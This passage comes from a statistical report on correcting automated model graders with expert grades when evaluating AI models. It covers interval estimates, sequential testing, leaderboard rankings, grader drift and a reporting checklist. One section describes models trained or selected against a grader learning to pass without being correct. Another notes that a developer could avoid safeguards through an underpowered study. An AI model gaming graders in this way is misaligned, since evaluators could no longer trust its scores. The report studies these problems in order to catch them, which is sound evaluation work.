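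If the true pass rate were exactly 70%, the observed rate from 100 expert grades would have a standard error of 4.6 points and would fall below 62.5% in only 5% of studies. That cutoff is 1.645 standard errors below 70% (one-sided limits use 1.645 instead of 1.96). The running example's 60% is below the cutoff, so the evaluator can clear the model. If the true rate is 60%, however, about 31% of such studies would give a result above the cutoff and fail to clear the model.

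The table shows how many expert grades the evaluator needs for an 80% chance of clearing a model that really is below the 70% limit. The last column shows the number needed when the evaluator also uses the running example's grader with an unlimited pool.

| True pass rate | Experts alone | With the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 20 |
| 60% | 136 | 78 |
| 65% | 534 | 305 |
| 68% | 3,286 | 1,879 |

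The formula is only approximate for the smallest numbers of grades. Testing a model close to the threshold takes so many grades that few evaluators could afford them, even with a good grader.

With a limit of 65%, the running example's 100 expert grades cannot show whether the model is above or below the limit. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 60 + 1.645 × 4.9, or about 68%, and the lower bound is about 52%. Tuned PPI narrows the range to between 54% and 67%, which still includes 65%. These results would trigger safeguards under a policy that requires them unless the evaluator shows that the model is below the limit, but not under one that requires them only once the evaluator shows that the model is above it. A policy should therefore state which of the two the evaluator has to show. Under the second type of policy, a developer could avoid safeguards by running a study too small to show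 that the model is above the limit.

**Testing through the grader's error rates.** Feng and colleagues designed their test to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit, but it also works for pass rates. It converts the limit into the pass rate the grader would give a model exactly at that limit, then allows for chance. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75, a true pass rate of 70% corresponds to a grader pass rate of 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 70.5%.

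The evaluator then lowers this figure, 70.5%, to allow for uncertainty in the grader's pass rate and in both error rates. With 900 model grades and the running example's 60 good and 40 bad answers, the combined standard error is 3.7 points, so the grader's pass rate must be below 70.5 − 1.645 × 3.7, or 64.4%, to clear the model. The grader passed 65%, so this test does not clear it. The 100 expert grades alone did, and so does tuned PPI, with an upper bound of 67%.

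Like the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the test helps only if the grader is accurate enough. Feng and colleagues prove that otherwise it has no more power than human grades alone. When they tried it on toxicity classifiers and on a chatbot's safety, the share of wrongly cleared models stayed near the intended 5%. Their guarantee of that rate is approximate, though, and may not hold when failures are rare or the human-graded sample is very small.

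### Checking the results more than once

Evaluators often test for a difference between models as expert grades come in and stop once it is significant. This makes false findings more common. If two models are equally good and the evaluator tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, at least one of the five tests will be significant in about 14% of studies. With ten evenly spaced tests, this rises to about 19%.

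If the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance, they can correct for the repeated testing with a stricter cut-off. With five equally spaced looks, requiring a difference of 2.41 standard errors at each look instead of 1.96 keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. The planned maximum rises by about 23%, from 777 questions to about 955, but the study will often stop earlier if the difference is real.

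*Anytime-valid* tests let the evaluator check the results after every grade and stop at any time. One way to build such a test is to imagine betting on model A. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and, on each question where the models' results differ, bets 20% of the current stake on A at even odds. If the models are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore declare A better as soon as the stake reaches 20.

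In the earlier example, A wins 60% of the questions on which the results differ. The stake then grows by about 2% per such question and typically reaches 20 after about 150 of them, or 600 questions in all, though the number varies widely between studies. Betting too much or too little makes the method slower, and the best fraction of the stake to bet depends on the unknown difference between the models.

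Anytime-valid testing lets an evaluator check results at any time, but Kotawala found that it roughly doubles the threshold a result must reach. An evaluator who looks only once but must reach 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.96 needs nearly three times as many questions for 80% power. An evaluator who collects grades in a few planned batches should therefore use the correction for a fixed number of looks, which raises the threshold less.

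### Comparing many models

A table of 37 models contains 666 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 33 false differences. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Holm's version gains some power by applying that strict cut-off only to the smallest p-value and relaxing it slightly for each larger one.

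*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of AI models as stand-ins for survey respondents, shows the effect of the Holm–Bonferroni correction on a table of that size. With 100 observations per model, the correction raised the smallest difference the study could detect with 80% power from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after the correction would take about three times as many observations. In the example of 60% against 55%, that is about 2,280 questions instead of 777.

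An evaluator can reduce the number of questions needed by deciding beforehand which comparisons matter. Comparing 36 models with one reference model, instead of with each other, would take about 1,615 questions. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a new model beats its predecessor makes one comparison, which needs no correction. Arawjo also recommends methods that account for the correlation between comparisons, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, because they are less strict than Bonferroni.

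Small tests cannot support many comparisons. Arawjo simulated choosing between eight prompts for a small model on 20 questions with known answers. The highest-scoring prompt was worse than the true best 43% of the time. After correction for the 28 pairwise comparisons, the worst prompt could be shown to be inferior in only 3% of simulated studies with 20 questions, compared with 97% of those with 80.

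Even large leaderboards often fail to separate neighbouring models. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions, had too few questions to detect four of the nine observed gaps between adjacent models in the top ten with 80% power. Allowing for the similarity of questions within each of the 14 subjects raised this to six gaps. A ranking based on a few hundred expert grades will usually be far less certain.

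### Rankings from human preferences

Many rankings come from people choosing the better of two answers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and calculates the chance that one beats another from the difference between their scores. These rankings can be very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on the website Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

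A model's range of possible ranks comes from the confidence intervals for all the score differences between models, widened so that they are all correct at once with the stated confidence. In a table of ten models, if the intervals place two models above a given model and five below it, its range is 3rd to 5th.

Ranking websites more often show pairs that include close rivals, new models or strong models, and revise these choices as votes come in. This can bias the scores, because the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation. Suppose people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can fit all three preferences, so the fitted ranking depends on which pair appeared most often, however many votes there are.

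Sargent and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the website would choose that pair, just as active statistical inference weights expert grades. Their method, PP-Rank, also adds a model grader's predicted preferences for many prompts without votes, and uses the votes to correct them. It can weight the grader differently for each pair of models, so unreliable predictions on one pair need not make the estimates for other pairs worse.

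They tested it on ten models' answers to about 64,000 prompts, using the average score of ten model graders as the prediction. Each simulated study had 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts without votes. In 90% of rounds, the simulation chose a pair from the five models currently ahead, and otherwise it chose any pair at random. The table shows the lowest coverage across all 45 score differences, for intervals meant to have 90% coverage.

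| Method | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|
| Votes alone, unweighted | 40% |
| Votes alone, weighted | 88% |
| Model grader alone | 0% |
| Ordinary tuned PPI | 0% |
| PP-Rank | 88% |

Ordinary PPI failed because it assumes that the votes are a random sample of all pairs. PP-Rank's intervals were 19% narrower than those from the weighted votes alone, which is equivalent to having about 50% more votes. But the estimated order matched the true order of all ten models in only 36% of studies, compared with 29% without the grader.

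Narrower questions are easier to answer. In a separate test, the goal was only to identify the best of ten models and show that the other nine were worse. With votes alone, choosing pairs at random succeeded in 38% of studies, and concentrating votes on models that might still be the best succeeded in 52%. Adding the model grader to the concentrated voting plan raised the success rate to 74%.

Sargent and colleagues also used the grader to reduce how often the website has to run expensive models. In simulations with four models priced between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens (the units of text that models process), a grader that knew the true probability of each preference cut the cost of the comparisons by 53% with no loss of precision. A mediocre grader cut the cost by 14%, and a useless one barely reduced it. They prove that, however good the grader is, the website must keep showing every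 pair with some minimum probability to estimate its win rate at the usual precision, because people's choices are partly unpredictable.

The votes in the main experiment came from a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer, so the results may not carry over to real voters. Experts are also unlikely to cast 10,000 votes. For an evaluator with a few hundred expert grades, the more practical lessons are to record the probability of every comparison and to ask whether one model is the best instead of ranking them all.

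## How the estimates go wrong and how to check them

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the expert-graded sample is reasonably large and random, that nobody used it to build the grader, and that the pool contains the same kind of answers as the sample. If one of these assumptions fails, the formulas still produce an estimate with a narrow interval, so the evaluator has to check each assumption separately.

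### Too few expert grades

Tuned PPI estimates its weight λ from the expert grades, which costs nothing in large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated what happens in small samples when the pool is unlimited. If both kinds of grade follow a normal distribution, tuned PPI beats the expert grades alone only when the correlation between them exceeds

1/√(n − 2)

An evaluator can also cross-fit the weight with two groups instead of five, which raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2). The last two columns show how much a completely useless grader adds to the variance.

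| Expert grades | Lowest useful correlation | Lowest useful correlation, cross-fitted | Variance added by a useless grader | Same, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 5% | 11% |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 3% | 7% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 2% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1% | 2% |

The running example's correlation of 0.66 is far above these thresholds, but real grades do not follow a normal distribution, and the thresholds can be too low. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81, the formulas predict that tuned PPI needs 4 labels to beat the labels alone, or 8 with cross-fitting. In the experiment, it needed about 10, or about 20 with cross-fitting.

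The confidence interval is a bigger problem because the usual formula treats the estimated weight as fixed in advance. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting variance estimate is always smaller than the estimate from expert grades alone, even when the true variance is larger. With 20 labels on the protein data, these intervals covered the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitted intervals had better coverage, about the same as intervals from the labels alone.

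Estimating the weight from the same grades also causes a small bias. The bias is about 0.2 points in the running example. With 20 expert grades it would be about 1 point, which hardly matters next to a margin of 16 points.

Tuned PPI can do worse than human labels alone when the grader gives nearly every answer the same verdict. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) estimated how often various chatbots refused to answer, using small samples of human labels and 1,000 model-labelled answers. Tuned PPI's average error was about 30% lower than that of human labels alone for one chatbot, but 20% higher for another. The best weight was similar for both, but the model's labels varied only half as much for the second chatbot.

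The tuning weight is unstable when the model grader gives nearly every answer the same grade. Suppose the grader passes 95% of answers and experts grade a sample of 20. About 36% of such samples contain no answers that the grader failed, and another 38% contain exactly one. With a large pool, the weight is the experts' pass rate among answers the grader passed minus their pass rate among answers it failed. If the sample contains one answer that the grader failed, and experts pass 18 of the other 19, the weight is 0.95 when they fail that one answer and −0.05 when they pass it, so a single expert verdict decides how much the model grades count.

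**Remedies.** Eyre and Madras shrink the weight towards zero by adding a constant to the variance of the model grades in its denominator, as in ridge regression. They also tried replacing the weight with an S-shaped curve that converts the grader's score into a probability. For the chatbot on which ordinary tuning did 20% worse than using the human labels alone, both methods did 10% better than the labels alone. The gains were largest at around 20 labels. With many more, the shrunken weight gave almost the same results as the ordinary one.

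Arawjo also shrinks the weight in evalstats and adds the weight's own uncertainty to the variance. This can reduce power by a few points when the grader is very accurate. Eyre and Madras's result is also one reason for his minimum of 15 expert grades.

Martinon and colleagues suggest a bootstrap version of PPI for fewer than 50 expert grades. There is little evidence that it works with so few, because the simulation they report used 500.

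A sample of 50 is therefore a sensible minimum if experts can grade that many. Mani and colleagues compared the methods over a range of plausible graders and found that tuned PPI was best across the whole range with 50 labels, but no method was with 20. With 15 to 50 grades, an evaluator can fix the weight in advance, based on an earlier study. This keeps the estimate unbiased and removes the noise in the weight, and the weight doesn't have to be optimal. With fewer than 15 grades, it is safer to ignore the model grader and report a Wilson interval.

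### Expert grades that are not a random sample

Experts often grade the answers that are easiest to reach, such as the first hundred in a file or those in their own specialty. This biases the correction, as in the earlier example with only easy questions.

A random sample can also stop being random if the experts leave some answers ungraded. Suppose they return 15 of the running example's 100 answers because those answers are too long or too unclear to judge. Of the other 85, the experts passed 56, the grader passed 54, and both passed 50. The experts would have passed only 4 of the 15 ungraded answers, but the grader passed 10, so leaving them out raises the tuned PPI estimate from 60.6% to 66.9%.

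Comparing the grader's pass rates does not reveal this problem. The grader passed 63.5% of the 85 answers that experts graded and 64.9% of all 1,000, so the sample looks representative. The only sign is the 15 missing grades, and replacing those answers with 15 easier ones would hide it without removing the bias.

The best remedy is to have another expert grade the 15 ungraded answers. If nobody can, the evaluator can calculate the estimate twice, counting all 15 as fails and then as passes. Here that gives a range of 57% to 72%, before allowing for sampling error.

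Comparing the sample with the pool is still worthwhile because it catches cruder mistakes. With 100 answers in the sample and 900 in the pool, chance alone would rarely make the grader's pass rates on the two sets differ by more than about 10 percentage points. The evaluator can compare topics and answer lengths in the same way. Arawjo's package draws the random sample and warns if the graded answers look unusual, though he notes that these checks cannot catch everything. In his simulations, tests that compare models on the same questions performed best when the samples were slightly non-random.

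### Graders that look better than they are

A model grader adjusted using the expert-graded sample looks more accurate on that sample than it is on new answers. Arawjo warns that even informal adjustments, such as rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements, have this effect. He reports that tools for building model graders rarely separate the answers used to adjust a grader from those used to check it.

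Selecting a prompt using the expert grades has a smaller effect than training on them, but it still matters. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the running example's 100 answers and keeps the one that agrees best with the experts. If all ten truly agree 84% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the best one will show about 90% agreement by luck. Its measured surplus of passes would shrink from 4 points to about 2.6, and the reported margin for full-weight PPI would shrink from 8.4 points to 7.0. The effect would usually be smaller with ten similar prompts, because they would make many of the same mistakes.

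If the grader's agreement with experts drops on new answers, this suggests that the grader was overfitted to the answers used to develop it. The evaluator can fix this by developing the grader on answers separate from those used for the estimate, or by cross-fitting it. If the grader is too poor and the evaluator improves it, the new version also needs expert grades that were not used to improve it.

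If the grader and the experts agree on all 30 answers in a sample, the measured error is zero on every answer, so full-weight PPI reports the grader's pass rate with a margin of error that reflects only the sampling of the pool. With 900 model grades and a 65% pass rate, that margin is 3.1 points. But 30 answers without a disagreement show only that the true disagreement rate is probably below about 10%. If all of those disagreements went in one direction, the estimate could be off by nearly 10 points.

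When the grader and the experts agree on every answer in the sample, Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers, one that only the grader passes and one that only the experts pass. The measured bias stays at zero, but the margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 9.2. The expert grades alone would give a margin of about 17 points. A report should say that it includes the two invented answers. Perfect agreement is also a reason to check whether the experts saw the model's grades, or whether someone used these answers to develop the grader.

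### Corrections that have gone out of date

A correction applies to one grader, one tested model and one mix of questions. Reusing it saves expert time, but any of the three can change. For example, *PromptOps* (2026) defines "judge drift" as a fall in agreement between a fixed grader and the people it imitates, and notes that new kinds of cases can cause it. The paper also found that repeatedly adjusting the grader's prompt could restore agreement after its researchers induced drift.

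Suppose the evaluator in the running example stores the correction "subtract 4 points" and uses it again a few months later. The tested model is the same, and experts would still pass 60% of its answers. But the provider has replaced the grader with a stricter version that passes 85% of good answers instead of 90%, and 10% of bad ones instead of 25%. The new grader passes 55% of 1,000 new answers (0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 10%).

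| Correction | Estimate (truth: 60%) |
|---|---|
| Stored mean error (subtract 4 points) | 51% |
| Rogan–Gladen with stored error rates | 46% |
| New grader's mean error (add 5 points) | 60% |

With the stored correction, the 95% interval is 42.6% to 59.4%, and the true value falls just outside it. Upgrading the grader made the estimate worse even though the new version agrees with experts more often, on 87% of answers instead of 84%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studies cases like this, where a new grader version changes the scores but the standard for a good answer stays the same.

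An evaluator who kept the 100 answers and their expert grades can correct for a new grader without using more expert time, by running the new grader on those answers and measuring its error again. Correcting for a changed model or question mix takes more expert time.

| What changed | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|
| The grader, its prompt or its settings | Run the new version on the stored expert-graded answers and on the pool |
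| The tested model | Have experts grade a random sample of the new model's answers |
| The question mix, same topics in new proportions | Estimate the pass rate for each topic and reweight, if the sample has enough grades per topic |
| The question mix, new topics | Have experts grade a random sample that includes the new topics |

When expert grades from one model are reused to evaluate another, a change in the share of good answers biases PPI, and a change in the grader's error rates biases both PPI and Rogan–Gladen. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Rogan–Gladen, using the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Without correction, Gemma was 13 points behind. Tuned PPI with separate grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 15 points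 because the grader could barely tell Gemma's good answers from its bad ones.

Rogan–Gladen's error was larger because dividing by J magnifies bias as well as noise. If the grader passes an extra 5% of one model's answers for reasons unrelated to their quality, the estimate rises by 5/J percentage points, which is about 8 points when J is 0.65 and 25 points when J is 0.2.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested whether a correction to a grader's scores learned in one subject area works in another. It fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the scores into probabilities, then measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual verdict. Over 448 combinations, the uncorrected grades averaged 0.414 (lower is better). Curves fitted on a different subject raised the error by 0.018 on average and made it worse in 55%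 of cases, while curves fitted on the new subject lowered it by 0.118.

To tell a change in the grader from a change in the model, evaluators can regularly run the grader on a fixed set of answers. Because the answers stay the same, any shift in their grades beyond the grader's usual randomness between runs must come from a change in the grader. In the example, the pass rate on the original 1,000 answers would drop from 65% to about 55%, which is too large a drop to be chance.

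A change in the tested model is harder to see, because only experts can detect it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) lists three signs that a correction no longer applies: the relation between model and expert grades differs between tested systems, new answers receive scores outside the range that experts checked, or recent errors are larger than earlier ones. For scores outside the range, it recommends reporting only rankings and bounds until experts have graded some of those answers.

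A change in the grader's error is easy to miss with few expert grades. If the grader's mean error moved from 4 points too high to 5 points too low, comparing the original 100 expert grades with 30 new ones would detect the change about 20% of the time, and comparing them with 100 new ones would detect it about 40% of the time. An evaluator who has new expert grades should therefore use them to compute a new correction, not only to test whether the old one still holds.

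A grader may fail to detect some changes in the tested model. *Who Drifted* (2026) corrected a cheap grader using 600 items that a stronger model had also graded, and checked the result on another 600. The correction removed the grader's consistent overscoring, but it could not help where the grader's scores had never reflected differences in quality, as with verbosity. If the tested model became wordier, this grader's scores might not reflect it.

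### Models trained or selected to please the grader

A correction measured on ordinary answers becomes invalid once the grader has influenced which answers the model gives, which can happen even without training. Suppose the model in the running example writes up to eight answers to each question, and the developer keeps the first one that the grader passes. If each attempt is independent, almost every question gets an answer that the grader passes. 84% of those answers are good, because experts passed 54 of the 64 that the grader passed.

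Selection has raised the true pass rate from 60% to 84%, but the grader now passes nearly 100% of answers. Subtracting the old 4 points gives 96%, which is 12 points too high, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives 115%, which is impossible. Both corrections fail because selection has removed most of the answers that the grader would have failed and kept the bad ones that it wrongly passes.

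Training a model on the grader's verdicts can have a stronger effect, because the model can learn to write answers that pass without being correct. One sign is that the grader's pass rate rises while the experts' pass rate rises less or not at all. Another is a growing gap between this grader and another that wasn't used in training.

Mild optimisation against a grader may do little harm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* had a model revise 40 items over six rounds using a grader's feedback, then scored the results with a grader from another model family. It ruled out gains of 0.26 standard deviations or more that were specific to the first grader. The experiment did not test longer or stronger optimisation, such as training, so it provides little evidence about models trained on millions of verdicts.

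Evaluators can fix this by having experts grade a random sample of the final model's answers, after all training and selection. They should also use a grader that the developer did not optimise against. In the example above, the original grader passes every remaining answer, so its grades no longer vary and cannot save any expert time.

### Graders that share the tested model's mistakes

If a model has a misconception, a grader built on the same model probably shares it and will pass answers that rely on it. This reduces the grader's specificity, as does the favouritism that some graders show towards their own model family.

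Suppose the running example's grader has a specificity of 0.50 instead of 0.75 on answers from its own model family. It then passes 74% of those answers instead of 64%. If the evaluator measured the 4-point correction on another family's answers, the estimate would be 70%, which is 10 points above the true value of 60%.

PPI removes this bias if the expert grades are on answers from the model being evaluated, but the automated grader's ρ² falls from 0.44 to 0.20. With an unlimited pool, the grader therefore saves a fifth of the expert grades instead of nearly half. Averaging several graders from the same family would not help much, because they would all miss the same mistakes.

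It is better to run two or three candidate graders on a separate development set and keep the one with the highest ρ² than to simply choose a grader from a different developer. Models from different developers may also share mistakes if they learned from similar text.

### Software

Three free Python packages cover most of the methods described so far.

| Package | Source | What it covers | Main limits |
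|---|---|---|---|
| ppi_py | The researchers who introduced PPI | Averages, medians and other quantiles, regression coefficients | No tests for comparing models and no special treatment of small samples |
| GLIDE | Martinon and colleagues | Averages, with random, stratified, active and cost-optimal sampling; tuned and stratified PPI; bootstrap intervals | Averages only |
| evalstats | Arawjo | Wilson and other small-sample intervals, nine corrected significance tests, corrections for many comparisons, random selection of answers for experts | Corrected comparisons need at least 50 model-graded answers and cannot include repeated runs |

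GLIDE suits an evaluator who wants one pass rate and can choose which answers experts see. evalstats is better for comparing models, especially with few expert grades. ppi_py is useful mainly for quantities other than averages.

The packages can give slightly different results on the same data. Eyre and Madras found that ppi_py kept the tuning weight between 0 and 1 and used a slightly smaller estimate of the covariance than the standard one. Both choices tend to make the weight smaller, which can help when there are few expert grades. GLIDE's version of Neyman allocation uses variation in the model grades as a stand-in for variation in the expert grades, so an overconfident grader can skew the allocation.

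All three packages take the expert grades as given. None can detect whether the experts were qualified or saw the model's grades before giving their own.

### A checklist

The list below combines the steps in this report with the reporting advice of Arawjo and Fiedler.

Before grading:

1. Define what counts as a pass, and decide whether the result is for these answers only or for a wider class of tasks.
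2. Develop the grader on separate answers. Then freeze the model version, prompt and settings.
3. Choose the margin of error, estimate ρ² cautiously, and calculate the number of expert grades. Plan for at least 50 if possible.
4. List every answer, including refusals and crashed runs, and draw the expert sample with a random number generator. Save the list, the random seed and the sampling probabilities.
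5. For a comparison, send experts every model's answers to the same questions.
6. Hide the model grades and the names of the tested models from the experts, and assign answers to them at random.
7. Choose the estimator and the comparisons, and decide when to stop collecting grades.

After grading:

8. Count the missing expert grades. Find another expert for them, or calculate the result with all of them as passes and then as fails.
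9. Compare the sample with the pool on the grader's pass rate, topic and answer length.
10. Calculate ρ², sensitivity, specificity and J for each tested model, with intervals. Investigate perfect agreement.
11. Have a second expert grade a random subset, plus any answer that carries a large weight in the estimate.
12. Apply the correction even if agreement is high, because tests on uncorrected model grades can produce false findings.

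In the report:

13. Give the grader's exact version, prompt and settings, and say how the evaluator developed it.
14. Describe the experts, how the evaluator selected the answers, how many grades are missing, and how often the experts agreed with each other.
15. Give the corrected estimate with its interval, the name of the method, and the experts' own average for comparison. State which sources of randomness the interval covers.
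16. Give ρ², J and the effective sample size, each with a range.
17. State when experts graded the answers, and whether the grader, the tested model or the questions have changed since.
18. If J is low or differs between the models, make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.
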